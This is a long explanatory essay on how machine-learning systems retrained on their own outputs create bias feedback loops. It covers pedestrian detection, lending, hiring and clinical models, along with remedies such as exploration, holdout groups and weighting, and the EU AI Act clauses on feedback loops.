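A detector has to learn what isn't a pedestrian as well as what is. For each place in an image, it estimates a probability p that a pedestrian is there. A common training penalty is

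−ln p if there is a pedestrian label, and −ln(1 − p) if there is none

The software normally treats every unlabelled part of an image as background, whether it shows an empty wall or a child everyone missed. Training then pushes the score for each part towards 1 if it is labelled as a pedestrian or 0 if it is treated as background, in proportion to the gap between the score and that target.

The girl's score is 0.1. Training would push it up with a force of 0.9 if she were labelled, but without a label it pushes the score down with a force of only 0.1. The main harm from a confident miss is therefore the lost correction. The downward push is stronger for a child whom the detector half recognises. If that child's score is 0.4, the missing label turns an upward push of 0.6 into a downward push of 0.4, so training weakens an ability the detector already had.

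Suppose that the training set contains many children who look much alike to the detector, and that a share q of them have labels. The average penalty is lowest when the detector gives all of them a score of q. If 60% of these children have labels, they will all score 0.6. The car would then detect all of them with a threshold of 0.5, including those the labelling model missed, but none of them with a threshold of 0.7. Real detectors use variants of this penalty and don't divide people into such uniform groups, but the calculation shows why missing labels can do less damage than their number suggests, or considerably more.

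Developers can also tell the software to ignore part of an image. KITTI, for example, has "don't care" regions, where a missing label doesn't have to count as background. If the developer ignored every place with a doubtful score, the girl's missing label would not train the next detector to treat her as background, but it would not learn to detect her either.

Sbeyti and colleagues measured the damage from label errors by adding errors to human labels. They trained a detector on 598 KITTI images, a tenth of the total they used. With the original labels, its mean average precision was 47.2%.

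| Error added to the labels | Mild version | Severe version |
|---|---|---|
| Remove 20% or 50% of the boxes | 41.9% | 29.4% |
| Add one or five false boxes per image | 41.6% | 33.3% |
| Shift and resize boxes by 10% or 20% in a fifth of the images | 39.4% | 35.0% |

The paper concludes that missing labels do the most damage across all the data tested. This is true of the severe versions, but in the mild ones misplaced boxes did more damage. The comparison is also uneven, because removing half of all boxes is a much bigger change than disturbing the boxes in a fifth of the images. The clearer result is that removing half of the labels lowered the detector's score by almost two-fifths.

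Sbeyti and colleagues then tried to repair the labels automatically. They added a box wherever the trained detector consistently found an object in blurred, flipped and otherwise altered copies of an image, and they removed boxes that matched nothing the detector found. In the severe cases, this recovered 96% of the loss from false boxes but only 59% of the loss from missing ones. Boxes missing from real data would probably be harder to restore. The experiment removed boxes at random, so the detector could still learn from many similar objects, whereas a labelling model may miss nearly every small child in the dark.

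### One round of retraining on road scenes

The same study shows what happens to pedestrians when a detector's own labels enter the training set. Sbeyti and colleagues trained one detector on human labels and a second on those labels plus the first detector's pseudo-labels. The first detector missed 23% of the objects it was meant to label on KITTI. It missed 64% on BDD100K, where it trained on only 698 images and had to label about 68,000 more.

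| Average precision | First detector | Second detector |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI: pedestrians | 36.8% | 37.5% |
| KITTI: cars | 66.0% | 67.6% |
| BDD100K: pedestrians | 17.1% | 13.6% |
| BDD100K: cars | 35.6% | 36.6% |
| BDD100K: bicycles | 9.6% | 7.5% |
| BDD100K: traffic lights | 7.8% | 9.1% |

On BDD100K, retraining improved the detector's score on cars but lowered its score on pedestrians by a fifth. On KITTI, where the labels were better, both scores improved. This resembles Zhu and colleagues' earlier finding that pseudo-labels help most where the first model is already good.

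Sbeyti and colleagues attribute such losses to rare object types that the first detector had not learned well. That doesn't fully explain the result for pedestrians, because they were more common in the data than buses and trucks, whose scores fell by less than a point, and traffic lights improved despite a very low starting score. When the researchers included images of rare objects in every training batch, the pedestrian score recovered to 15.8%, still below the first detector's score.

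The scores are far too low for use in a real car because the first detector learned from so few human labels. The experiment also stopped after one round and did not separate children from adults. But it shows that automatic labels can make a detector worse at finding pedestrians while it gets better at finding cars.

### Tests that contain the same gaps

The developer's tests of the new detector before release may not reveal the problem if the test labels come from the same labelling model as the training labels. Suppose a test set contains 100 children and the labelling model has labelled 60 of them. The new detector finds 54 of those 60 and 10 of the other 40. The measured miss rate is 10%, although the detector missed 36 of the 100 children. The 10 unlabelled children it found are also counted as false alarms, so a better version that found 20 of the 40 unlabelled children would appear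 less precise.

Companies use more than a single score to evaluate their networks. Elluswamy describes test sets that Tesla balances so that ordinary motorway driving doesn't dominate them. He also shows a replay of an old failure, in which a car came rather close to a pedestrian, and the newer network starts to move aside much earlier. A library of such failures is valuable because each case is a known mistake, but it can't include the girl because nobody knows about her.

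Rivian runs each new release through millions of miles of recorded scenarios in simulation. It also runs unreleased features in the background of customers' cars and compares them with the human driver and the previous version. If both versions missed a child, comparing them would show no difference, but the comparison with the driver could reveal the miss if the driver slowed down for her.

Waymo's Critic checks the driving system, and the company warns that without a good critic the system risks "grading its own homework". But Waymo says the driving system, the simulator and the Critic all build on the same foundation model, so they might share some blind spots, although its account gives no evidence that they do. The simulator can build a scene from a compact description of the objects in it. If that description comes from a recording in which no model detected the girl, she won't be in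 the simulated street. Waymo also uses human experts and a separate safety review before each release.

### A toy model of repeated retraining

A simple equation shows what could happen if these gaps carried over from one version to the next. The numbers are invented for illustration and do not describe any real car:

next miss rate = b + a × u × current miss rate

Here b is the miss rate the detector would have with perfect labels, u is the share of labels that nobody checks for missing people, and a is the fraction of missing labels that turn into new misses. The equation assumes the labelling model misses the same share of people as the current detector. It has the same form as the equation given at the start for a stable but biased loop.

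Let b be 5% for adults and 15% for children, perhaps because children are smaller in the image. Let a be 0.8 and u be 0.9, so each round carries over 72% of the previous miss rate.

| | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels | 5.0% | 15.0% | 10.0 |
| After one round of retraining | 8.6% | 25.8% | 17.2 |
| After two rounds | 11.2% | 33.6% | 22.4 |
| After five rounds | 15.4% | 46.1% | 30.7 |
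| Eventually | 17.9% | 53.6% | 35.7 |
| Eventually, if people check half the labels | 8.3% | 25.0% | 16.7 |

The loop multiplies both miss rates by the same factor, so the rate for children stays three times the rate for adults, but the gap between them more than triples in percentage points. The ratio also grows if reviewers catch missing adults more often than missing children. If they catch half of the missing adults but only a tenth of the missing children, the rates settle at 8.3% for adults and 53.6% for children, a ratio above six.

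The result also depends on where the labels come from. If the offline labelling model misses only half as many people as the detector in the car, the miss rates settle at 7.8% for adults and 23.4% for children. If the developer never retrains the labelling model on its own labels, that model's miss rate stays fixed. If it misses 15% of children, the detector would miss 25.8% of them in every round, so the bias would persist without growing. Waymo's and Rivian's public accounts don't make clear how far their labelling models learn from earlier automatic labels.

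The least realistic assumption is that b never changes. Cameras and networks improve, so the only sign of a loop could be that detection improves more slowly for children than for adults.

### Ten rounds without human labels

An experiment with repeated rounds had more mixed results than the toy model. In *Approaching Outside*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied detectors that learn from lidar without human labels. The first bounding boxes come from simple rules, for example that something present on one drive down a street and absent on the next is probably a road user. Each detector then labels the training data for the next one, for up to ten rounds.

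Zhang and colleagues, who class pedestrians as small, report that the detectors favoured near and large objects in every round. The detectors also gradually lost the ability to find rarer objects, such as bicycles. But in the paper's scores for an earlier method, MODEST, detection of distant objects improved over the ten rounds.

| MODEST, average precision seen from above | First detector | After ten rounds |
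|---|---|---|
| nuScenes dataset: 0–30 metres | 16.5% | 24.8% |
| nuScenes dataset: 30–50 metres | 1.3% | 5.5% |
| Lyft dataset: 0–30 metres | 65.7% | 73.8% |
| Lyft dataset: 30–50 metres | 41.4% | 62.8% |

The gap in scores between near and distant objects widened by four points on nuScenes and narrowed by 13 on Lyft. The first labels were poor, and each detector could generalise beyond them, which the toy model doesn't allow for. The scores combine all types of road user, so they can't show whether pedestrian detection improved along with car detection.

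Zhang and colleagues compare the mix of objects before and after each round and give extra weight to any group whose share has shrunk. In their method, this raised the score at 30 to 50 metres from 8.3% to 11.1%. The extra weight goes only to objects that already have a box, so it would not help a child no detector has found.

Neither these experiments nor the companies' accounts report miss rates for children and adults in a deployed fleet over several rounds of retraining. There is evidence for the separate links, but it is an inference that they combine into a lasting or growing gap on real roads.

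### Other sensors and other viewpoints

The loop weakens whenever a person the detector missed is labeled using a source that does not make the same mistake. Lidar is a good candidate in the dark because it supplies its own light, so it might measure an upright shape between parked cars where the camera shows only shadow. Rivian plans to fit lidar to future versions of its R2 model and use these cars as a large "ground truth fleet", whose lidar data help train the rest of the system. According to Rivian's presentation, other companies typically have only tens or hundreds of special cars for this purpose.

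Waymo argues, based on its 200 million driverless miles, that self-driving cars need lidar and radar as well as cameras. It has a commercial interest in this, because its rival Tesla uses cameras alone, but the physical reasoning is sound. Radar can detect objects through fog and heavy rain, and Rivian says that adding it helps its cars detect partly hidden objects.

How a developer combines sensor data affects whether one sensor's detections can be checked against another's. Rivian merges the data from all its sensors early, inside a single network. This should improve detection, but the network produces only one combined result, so there is no separate lidar result to compare with the camera's. To find the girl through a mismatch between sensors, the developer would have to run a separate lidar detector on the recording.

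Lidar also has trouble with small and distant objects, as Zhang and colleagues note, because few of its pulses hit them. At 40 metres, a sensor that sends out a pulse every tenth of a degree, horizontally and vertically, would hit an adult 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide with about 170 pulses. It would hit a child 1.1 metres tall and 35 centimetres wide with about 80. At 80 metres, the figures drop to about 44 and 20.

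A parked car that hides a pedestrian from a camera will usually also hide her from a lidar on the same roof, but another vehicle may have a clear view. *Learning 3D Perception from Others' Predictions* (Yoo, Feng and colleagues, 2024) used detections from one car as training labels for a second car up to 100 metres away. At first, the borrowed labels covered only 55% of the objects that the second car should have detected. The first car's human-made labels did no better, so the gaps came mainly from the cars seeing different things and from small errors in timing and position that put many boxes in the wrong place. Correcting the positions and letting the second car's detector fill in some of the gaps raised coverage to 74%.

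### Human drivers and passengers

A human driver who slows down for the girl provides a kind of label, even if nobody draws a box around her. This matters most for systems like Tesla's, where, according to Elluswamy, a single network turns video directly into steering and acceleration and no longer has to detect pedestrians as a separate step. Such a system trains on video paired with how someone drove. If the driver slowed down, the network can learn to slow down for children like her, even if no detector has ever found one.

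If the driver did not react, the network learns from the example to drive on. That may be correct for a child who is standing still, but people also drive badly. Rivian admits that many of its recordings show drivers rolling through stop signs, and it uses written road rules to rank better alternatives above that behaviour. Human driving can also introduce its own bias, as the Austin footage showed.

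Fully driverless cars provide less of this human signal. Waymo used to depend heavily on manual driving for its training data, but its driverless mileage now far exceeds its manual mileage. For each event that the Critic flags, the company generates a better way to drive and trains on that. This can correct a dangerous pass only if the Critic flags it.

Passengers and bystanders can report a close call even if the models missed the pedestrian. These reports over-represent the most dangerous misses, which is useful, but they are unlikely to include a child who stayed on the kerb. An empty taxi has no passenger to notice her, and a seven-year-old is less likely than an adult to report that a car came too close.

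### When every check misses the same child

As with successive camera frames, several imperfect checks work best together when they fail for different reasons. Suppose three checks each find 70% of the people missing from the labels. If their failures are independent, 2.7% of those people remain unlabelled. If all three checks miss the same people, 30% remain unlabelled, the same as with one check.

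Darkness affects a camera but not lidar, so the two are likely to fail separately when the pedestrian is an adult in a dark coat on an open pavement. A small child behind a parked car is harder to detect because the car blocks both sensors and her size reduces the detail either would capture. A human driver may not see her in time to react either. If no frame shows her clearly, a larger labelling model won't have the detail it needs to label her.

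In the toy model, miss rates without any checks would settle at 25% for adults and 75% for children. Independent checks for adults and fully overlapping ones for children would leave those rates at about 5% and 20%. The checks would greatly reduce the danger to both groups, but the ratio of the children's miss rate to the adults' would rise from three to almost four.

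## Detecting a feedback loop and correcting for it

An ordinary test can miss a feedback loop because the test cases usually come from the same process as the training data. Suppose 80 of every 100 loan applicants from one group would repay. A lender's first model approves 50 of 100 applicants, and 45 repay. The retrained model approves only 20 of the next 100, and 19 repay. Repayment among approved borrowers has risen from 90% to 95%, but the number of good borrowers turned away has risen from 35 to 61. The lender can measure only the first change, because the applicants it refuses have no loan to repay.

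Testing a scorecard only on previously approved borrowers can greatly underestimate how many of its loans will go bad. In a lending simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, such tests gave an estimate of 1.4%, while the true figure on a sample of all applicants was 21%.

A feedback loop may take years to have a visible effect, but most software testing examines a system as it is now. Biswas, She and Kang (2023), in *Towards Safe ML-Based Systems in Presence of Feedback Loops*, give the example of a score that American doctors and pharmacists use to judge a patient's risk of opioid overdose. A patient who gets too little pain relief may try other doctors. The extra visits can raise the score, which makes the next doctor more likely to refuse a prescription. Biswas and colleagues propose simulating such chains before deployment and then monitoring a figure that would reveal them, such as the share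 of people in a neighbourhood who are refused a prescription. A rise in that figure would be a reason to investigate but would not show the cause.

### Checks that can reveal a loop

The most useful check is a test set with independent ground truth, meaning correct answers collected without the deployed model's influence. A lender can use the outcomes of randomly approved loans, as Monedo did. For street scenes, people can search whole images without seeing the model's boxes. If developers keep the set fixed and out of training, they can compare every version of the model on the same cases. But a fixed set goes out of date, and developers who repeatedly choose the version that scores best on it will gradually fit their models to it. Adding a fresh sample each year, and testing both old and new versions on it, helps with both problems.

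An expert's label may still depend on the model's prediction. Adam and colleagues warn that seeing a prediction may bias a clinician. They suggest recording the clinician's opinion both just before and just after the prediction appears, for a random fraction of patients.

Developers also need to compare results by group from one version to the next. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) compared updating a hospital model with fully retraining it when the model gains access to laboratory results that only some patients have. When each model flagged its highest-ranked 20% of visits, the updated model caught 4.2% of the patients without lab results who needed admission, and the retrained model caught 18.8%. For patients with lab results, the updated model did better by about four percentage points. An average over all patients could easily have hidden the harm. Separate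 alert thresholds for each group brought the catch rate for patients without lab results back above 20%.

A gap like this doesn't prove that a feedback loop is at work, since here a single update caused it without repeated retraining. To trace the cause, developers need to record which version of the model produced or influenced each label, what score the model gave, whether a person saw that score, and what the person then did. A simulation study described in the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* similarly concluded that hospitals need to track which individuals the predictions affected.

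Labels corrupted by a model's errors are hard to identify later. Adam and colleagues tried three methods of finding them. On income data, all three found randomly placed label errors better than chance. On credit data, none found the model's own errors better than chance. A random error tends to stand out among similar cases, but a model makes the same mistake on many similar cases, so its false labels match one another.

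Developers who have recorded which data a model influenced can train one new model on all the data and another without the influenced part, then test both on independent ground truth. They should also train a third after removing the same number of records at random, to see how much of the difference comes from having less data. Colacci and colleagues made a comparison of the first kind in their simulations of CHARTwatch, the Toronto hospital model.

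The same comparison suggests permanently excluding the influenced records from the training data. Of the methods that Adam and colleagues tried on hospital data, dropping every new case the model had flagged was the most effective. This removes the distorted outcomes, but it also leaves the next model with no new examples of the patients whom the current model rates most at risk.

### Weighting records by their chance of being observed

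If some cases are more likely than others to enter the data, developers can give the under-recorded ones more weight. In inverse-probability weighting, each recorded case counts as 1/p cases, where p is the probability that it would be recorded. The estimated total is

Σ yᵢ / pᵢ

where the sum covers the recorded cases and yᵢ is the outcome of case i. The policing correction that discards records from heavily patrolled areas uses the same principle.

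Suppose 100 drug sales take place in each of two areas, and officers are present 90% of the time in one and 10% in the other. They record about 90 sales in the first area and 10 in the second. Dividing these counts by 0.9 and 0.1 gives the correct figure of 100 for both.

This is only right on average. If officers witness each sale independently of the others, the typical error grows quickly as p shrinks.

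| Time officers are present | Average number recorded | Average estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 100 | 3 |
| 10% | 10 | 100 | 30 |
| 1% | 1 | 100 | 99 |
| 0% | 0 | none possible | – |

If officers watch an area 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that they record nothing, which makes the estimate zero. One record makes the estimate 100, and two make it 200. Analysts often cap the weights to reduce this noise, but a cap brings back some of the bias. With a maximum weight of 5, the average estimate for the area that officers watch 10% of the time would be 50, half the true number.

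When everyone with a high predicted risk receives an intervention, there are no untreated high-risk records to weight. This usually happens when an organisation follows a strict cut-off. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) gives the example of hospitals that offer extra support after discharge to every patient whose risk score exceeds 10. Weighting cannot recover what would have happened to these patients without the support, because none of them went without it.

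The method also requires knowing p. A department that assigns patrols by lottery knows p exactly, but most organisations have to estimate it from the recorded features. The estimate will be wrong if something unrecorded affected the decision. Weighting has had modest results in lending. At Monedo, weighting the training data reduced the share of defaulters among the applicants ranked safest from 23.9% to 23.5%. When Kozodoi and colleagues used weights to predict how well a scorecard would rank all applicants, the error was slightly larger than without them.

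### Exploration in lending and hiring

A lender can observe the missing outcomes through exploration, which means deliberately making some decisions that the model would not choose. In the earlier example, a bank refused everyone in group B because it believed that 60% would repay, when the true figure was 80%. If it lent to 100 of them as an experiment, about 80 would repay. Its estimate would rise to 140 out of 200, or 70%, and it would begin lending to the group normally. This experiment should be profitable, but a similar one with a group whose true repayment rate is 60% would lose money, and the bank can't tell in advance which kind of group it has.

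Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, show that a lender can fail to learn a good lending rule if it starts too cautiously. They simulated a new bank that needs 70% of its borrowers to repay in order to break even. The bank first lends only to people above some credit score, on a scale from 300 to 820, and then fits a model to the repayments. When the initial cut-off was 650 or higher, the bank learned a practically useless rule, however much data it collected. Some lower cut-offs led to nearly optimal rules.

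Starting with a lower cut-off is only a partial solution, because any fixed cut-off leaves some people unobserved. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that a bank that starts out too strict will never reach the best rule if each retrained model approves only people the previous model would have approved. Some common training methods change a model only in response to errors, so if the current model already fits all its recorded cases, the retrained model won't approve anyone it would have refused.

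One remedy is for a bank to give every loan applicant some chance of approval. It can approve everyone it expects to repay and approve the others at random, with a probability that falls as their predicted risk rises. Randomly refusing applicants who are likely to repay would be unfair to them and would produce no outcomes to learn from.

Kilbertus and colleagues tested such exploring rules on records of people in Florida whom officials had assessed with COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. In the simulation, each rule was used to choose whom to release and was updated 200 times. A fixed cut-off did slightly better at first, but the exploring rules soon did better. After about 100 updates, their overall results were better even with their early mistakes included, and they also had a smaller gap in release rates between white people and others. The simulation assumed the COMPAS records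 were complete, although they probably leave out outcomes for people whom a court never released.

For hiring, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, used nearly 89,000 applications for professional jobs at a large American company. They compared the recruiters' choices of whom to interview with those of two models. The standard model picked the applicants it thought most likely to be hired. The exploring model added a bonus for uncertainty:

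score = estimated chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

For example, an applicant with an estimated chance of 20% and an uncertainty of 2 points scores about 24. Someone with an unusual background might have an estimated chance of 15% but an uncertainty of 8 points. That applicant would score about 31 and get the interview.

| Who chose the applicants | Black or Hispanic share of those chosen | Share of those chosen who are hired |
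|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

Both models beat the recruiters by a wide margin, but the standard one more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those chosen. Exploration reversed that, but led to about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the standard model. The bonus goes to anyone whose application differs from those in the training data, whether or not they belong to a minority, and it shrinks as the model learns about similar people. The gain in diversity will therefore last only if the newly chosen applicants do well.

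The study replayed past applications, so the models could learn only from people whom recruiters had actually interviewed. If the exploring model selected 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed five of them, it learned from those five. Li and colleagues estimated the models' hiring rates by weighting the outcomes of similar applicants who were interviewed. This assumes that recruiters knew little about the applicants beyond what was in the data. The assumption is plausible here because recruiters saw standardised applications and never met the applicants, and applicants chosen by strict recruiters did no better than those chosen by lenient ones. A harder problem is that "hired" records a manager's decision. If managers are biased against a group, interviewing more of its members will add more biased labels to the training data.

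### Who bears the cost of exploratory decisions

Monedo's 1,967 randomly approved loans led to about 530 more defaults than the same number of normally approved loans would have. The company lost money but gained data it could use for years. The borrowers who defaulted did not benefit from that data, and a default can make it harder to borrow again. A lender can limit the harm by keeping exploratory loans small and choosing applicants just below the cut-off, but it then learns little about applicants far below it.

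Employers can interview only a limited number of applicants, so exploration may mean that someone with a higher estimated chance loses an interview to someone whose estimate is less certain. The rejected applicant is harmed, but the employer was never sure that the ranking was right.

Pretrial release is much harder to justify as an experiment, because a defendant released so that the court can learn from the outcome may harm a stranger. Kilbertus and colleagues consider it unethical to release defendants by coin flip. Some judges are already more lenient than others, and this variation provides some of the same information without added randomness.

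### Withholding predictions from a random group

Outcome feedback requires a different experiment because the records, though complete, show what happened after people acted on the prediction. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes withholding the prediction for a random group of patients and training the next model only on their data.

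Their main example is ASPRE, a score that estimates a pregnant woman's risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. Aspirin lowers the risk but carries a slight risk of its own, so doctors use the score to decide who should take it. If developers retrained the score on all patients, women whom aspirin had protected would look as if they had never been in danger. In the holdout group, doctors would give the best care they could without a score. A new score trained on this group would estimate the risk under ordinary care, which is what doctors need to know when deciding whether to do more.

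Patients who received a score but no treatment can't replace the holdout group, since doctors usually left them untreated because their scores were low.

The size of the group involves a trade-off. Suppose 10,000 women are due to give birth. Going without a score costs each woman in the holdout group one unit of harm, and a score trained on n women costs each of the others 100/n units through its errors. With these invented figures, the total harm is

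n + (10,000 − n) × 100/n

Holding out 100 women gives a total of 10,000, because the new score is no better than having no score. Holding out 5,000 gives 5,100. The best choice is 1,000, which gives a total of 1,900.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that refusing to use a holdout group can be the less ethical choice, because a biased score harms everyone who relies on it. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the total harm under their approach need grow only in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the size of the population. In a population eight times as large, the total harm would be four times as large, so the harm per person would halve. With a permanently biased score, the harm per person would stay the same. The argument is strong for large health systems but weaker for a small hospital or a rare disease, where a useful holdout group might have to include most of the patients.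 Doctors who have used the score for years may also remember its patterns and treat women in the holdout group accordingly.

A hospital that wants to test a model rather than retrain it can randomise the treatment instead of pausing it. Chen and colleagues point out that pausing an established programme might leave its staff without work, whereas a randomised trial can keep them as busy as before. Outcomes in the control group show how well the model predicts what happens without treatment.

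Including the treated patients would make the test larger but could bias it. Suppose one model gives its highest scores to the patients whom treatment helps most. Many of them recover, so the model appears to have been wrong about them, and a worse model may win the comparison. Chen and colleagues therefore use the control group to estimate what would have happened to the treated patients without treatment, and weight the treated patients accordingly. In their experiments, this method picked the better model more reliably than using the control group alone, but it still requires a control group.

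### Aiming human labels at weak groups

When the loop runs through pseudo-labels, developers can often correct it by adding human labels, though the result depends on which groups those labels cover. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment with toxic comments, balancing the groups and doubling the number of human labels turned several losses into gains. Developers first have to find out which groups the model handles badly, which requires a test set with independent ground truth for each group.

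Developers also need a way to find the cases to label. A common approach is to have people label the examples the model is least certain about. This finds many borderline errors but misses confident ones, such as a child that a detector gave a score of 0.01. Developers can instead choose examples by facts that don't depend on the model, such as time and place. If one in 200 random street images contains a child, labelling 2,000 of them will find about ten images with children. If one in five images taken outside schools at closing time contains a child, labelling 2,000 of those will find about 400. These children will mostly be walking in daylight, so developers would still need images from other places and after dark.

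Taori and Hashimoto found that when human labels run out, drawing labels at random from the model's probabilities distorts the overall proportions less than always taking the most likely label. Sampling this way doesn't help with a child to whom the model gives almost no probability.

### Corrections tested over several rounds

Few researchers have checked whether their corrections still work after repeated retraining. In *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) looked for methods tested in multi-round simulations or on live users. They screened 347 records and found 24 suitable studies, 22 of them on recommender systems. An earlier survey that they cite is a better guide to how rare such tests are. In that survey, 115 of 127 studies had tested their methods only on past data, without updating the model. The share of 24 out of 347 understates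 how often researchers run such tests, because many of the other records had nothing to do with feedback loops.

Of the 24 studies, 13 measured only performance, such as how often users clicked, 4 measured only fairness, and 7 measured both. Ten studies included live users, and only three of those reported any measure of fairness. Stoecker and colleagues also cite simulations in which a correction that worked at first failed in the long run.

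Whether a fairness rule can hold over several rounds depends partly on what it requires a developer to measure. A lender knows whom it approved, so it can enforce equal approval rates in every round. In the COMPAS simulation, Kilbertus and colleagues achieved equal release rates after 200 updates, though the decisions became less useful by the researchers' own measure. But equal approval rates can conceal a failure, because a bank that refuses everyone also satisfies the rule. In the lending simulation, the strictest starting cut-offs produced decision rules that were equal between groups but useless to the bank.

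A rule that equalises errors is closer to what most people mean by fairness, but a lender can't measure its wrongful refusals without lending to some applicants it would otherwise refuse. Equalising the errors in its records may leave the real errors unequal. Earlier results also show that equal approval rates can lower a disadvantaged group's credit scores if they lead to too many defaults, and that a penalty for unequal errors can stop retraining from converging.

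Hashimoto and colleagues, who studied users who stop using a speech recogniser, proposed training the model to reduce the error for its worst-served users instead of the average error. They proved that this limits the error for every group in each round, provided the group's share of users stays above an assumed minimum. The developer doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. But the method needs correct labels, so it works better for loops in which users leave than for loops in which the labels are false.

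### What can replace exploration in a vehicle

A car can't explore the way a lender does. It would have to keep driving when the detector reports a pedestrian to find out whether the report was right, and if it was, the car might kill someone. The experiment would also teach the developer very little, because the camera records the pedestrian whether or not the car brakes. The developer lacks correct labels for the people the detector missed.

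The developer can therefore explore by varying which recordings it collects, without changing how the car drives. Each car could upload a few seconds of video at random moments, in addition to the clips selected by its triggers, and people could label these random clips without seeing the model's boxes. If the developer knows the probability of each upload, it can use inverse-probability weighting to estimate the miss rate over all driving. The cost is mostly labour. About 400 children are enough to estimate a miss rate of 40% to within five percentage points. If one clip in 500 contains a child, the developer must label about 200,000 clips, though it can reduce the number by sampling more often near schools and giving those clips less weight. Random sampling with these weights removes the bias of the triggers, but not the limits of the camera or the labellers.

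A new model can run safely in the background on real streets, without controlling the car. Suppose the current detector misses 100 children on a set of drives, and the new one finds 20 of them but misses five that the current one found. A reviewer who checks every disagreement will see that the new detector finds 15 more children overall. The 80 children that both detectors miss produce no disagreement, so the comparison measures the improvement correctly but doesn't show how many children remain undetected.

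Hospitals run similar silent trials, in which clinicians don't see the predictions. Adam and colleagues note that such trials can't capture how errors grow through retraining, because a prediction that nobody sees can't change an outcome. Likewise, a silent test of a driving model doesn't show how pedestrians would react to its driving, or how its labels would affect the next version.

In a staged test, staff place a child-sized dummy on a closed track, so they know the right answer without consulting any model. If the car detects the dummy in all 300 of 300 independent trials, the developer can be 95% confident that the miss rate under those conditions is below 1%. But a detector may recognise a familiar dummy more easily than a real child, and staff can only stage situations they have thought of. If they take their ideas from the fleet's own records, the tests will leave out the same children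 as the training data. Crash reports and observations by people at the roadside are better sources of situations to test.

A simulator can repeat a dangerous scene thousands of times with different clothes, light and speeds. Scenes copied from automatically labelled recordings inherit the gaps in those labels, so it's better to set the number and positions of children using independent counts. It's also better to rebuild some staged tests in the simulator and check whether the detector misses the simulated dummy as often as the real one. If the simulated pictures are clearer than real ones, the simulated miss rate will be too low.

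Survey vehicles with lidar and thermal cameras can find people whom an ordinary camera misses. Their labels are less independent if the lidar detector learned from boxes that a camera model drew, or if the vehicles mostly drive on weekday mornings in good weather. The developer also needs to know how many people all the sensors missed. When ecologists count animals, they solve a similar problem by comparing two separate searches. Suppose 100 children are present, the camera finds 60 and lidar finds 70. If the two sensors fail independently, both will find about 42 of the same children. Multiplying 60 by 70 and dividing by 42 gives the true total of 100, although the two sensors together found only 88.

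If both sensors tend to miss the same small children behind parked cars, they might have 55 detections in common. They would have found 75 children between them, and the same calculation would give a total of 76. The developer would conclude that one child was missing from the data, when 25 were missing. Staged tests can expose this mistake, because the staff know how many dummies they put out.

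## What law and vehicle safety rules require

Developers mostly decide whether to run checks like these, but some laws now require part of the work. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, mentions feedback loops by name. It bans a few uses of AI and sets detailed duties for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that score loan applicants or sort job applications. Most of these duties fall on the *provider*, meaning the organisation that develops a system and sells it or puts it into use, including a bank that builds its own scorecard.

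### Two clauses on feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Such a system's biased outputs may affect the data it takes in later, creating what the article calls "feedback loops". According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must remove this risk or reduce it as far as possible, and mitigate any loops that remain.

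Article 10(2) covers the data used to train and test a high-risk system, whether or not the system keeps learning. The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the current text. Providers must examine the data for biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". They must also take appropriate measures against the biases they find, identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance, and work out how to address those gaps.

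For a lender, the lack of repayment records for refused applicants could be such a gap. The lender could approve some applicants at random, buy outside data or adjust its model, but Article 10 doesn't prescribe a remedy or give a test for whether the lender has done enough.

A scorecard whose refusals shape its next training set seems to fall within the clause, because Article 10 is about training and test data, and the recital that explains it, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, names historical data as a source of bias. The word "inputs" may cause some confusion because the Act defines input data, the data from which a system produces an output, separately from training data, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

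Looking for bias can require data on ethnicity or health, which EU privacy law restricts. An amending law adopted in July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, lets more organisations use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. For systems outside the high-risk class, it allows this but does not require it.

### Whether periodic retraining counts as continued learning

Many of the models in earlier sections change only when developers retrain them. It is unclear whether these models "continue to learn" in the sense of Article 15(4).

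In a non-binding guide to robustness, Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) recommends applying its measures for continued learning to systems retrained through an update process as well as to those that learn automatically. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) instead read the Act's clause on continued learning as covering only online learning, in which a model updates itself during use. They think feedback loops in other systems may still fall under Article 15(1), which requires consistent performance throughout a system's life.

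The narrower reading fits the wording better. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page describes systems that continue to learn as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". The broader reading better serves the clause's purpose, because a bank that retrains its scorecard by hand every quarter lacks the same repayment records as one whose scorecard updates itself every night. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. In the meantime, Article 10 applies to both banks, so the dispute mainly concerns whether the bank that retrains by hand must also meet Article 15(4)'s stricter standard of reducing the risk "as far as possible".

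AESIA's guide also shows how a correction process that looks sensible can leave a feedback loop in place. In one example, a system helps police spot false crime reports. Officers can correct its mistakes, and developers can use those corrections in later training. But if the system marks a genuine complaint as false and the police drop the case, the mistake may go unnoticed. The corrections would then come mostly from cases that officers kept investigating.

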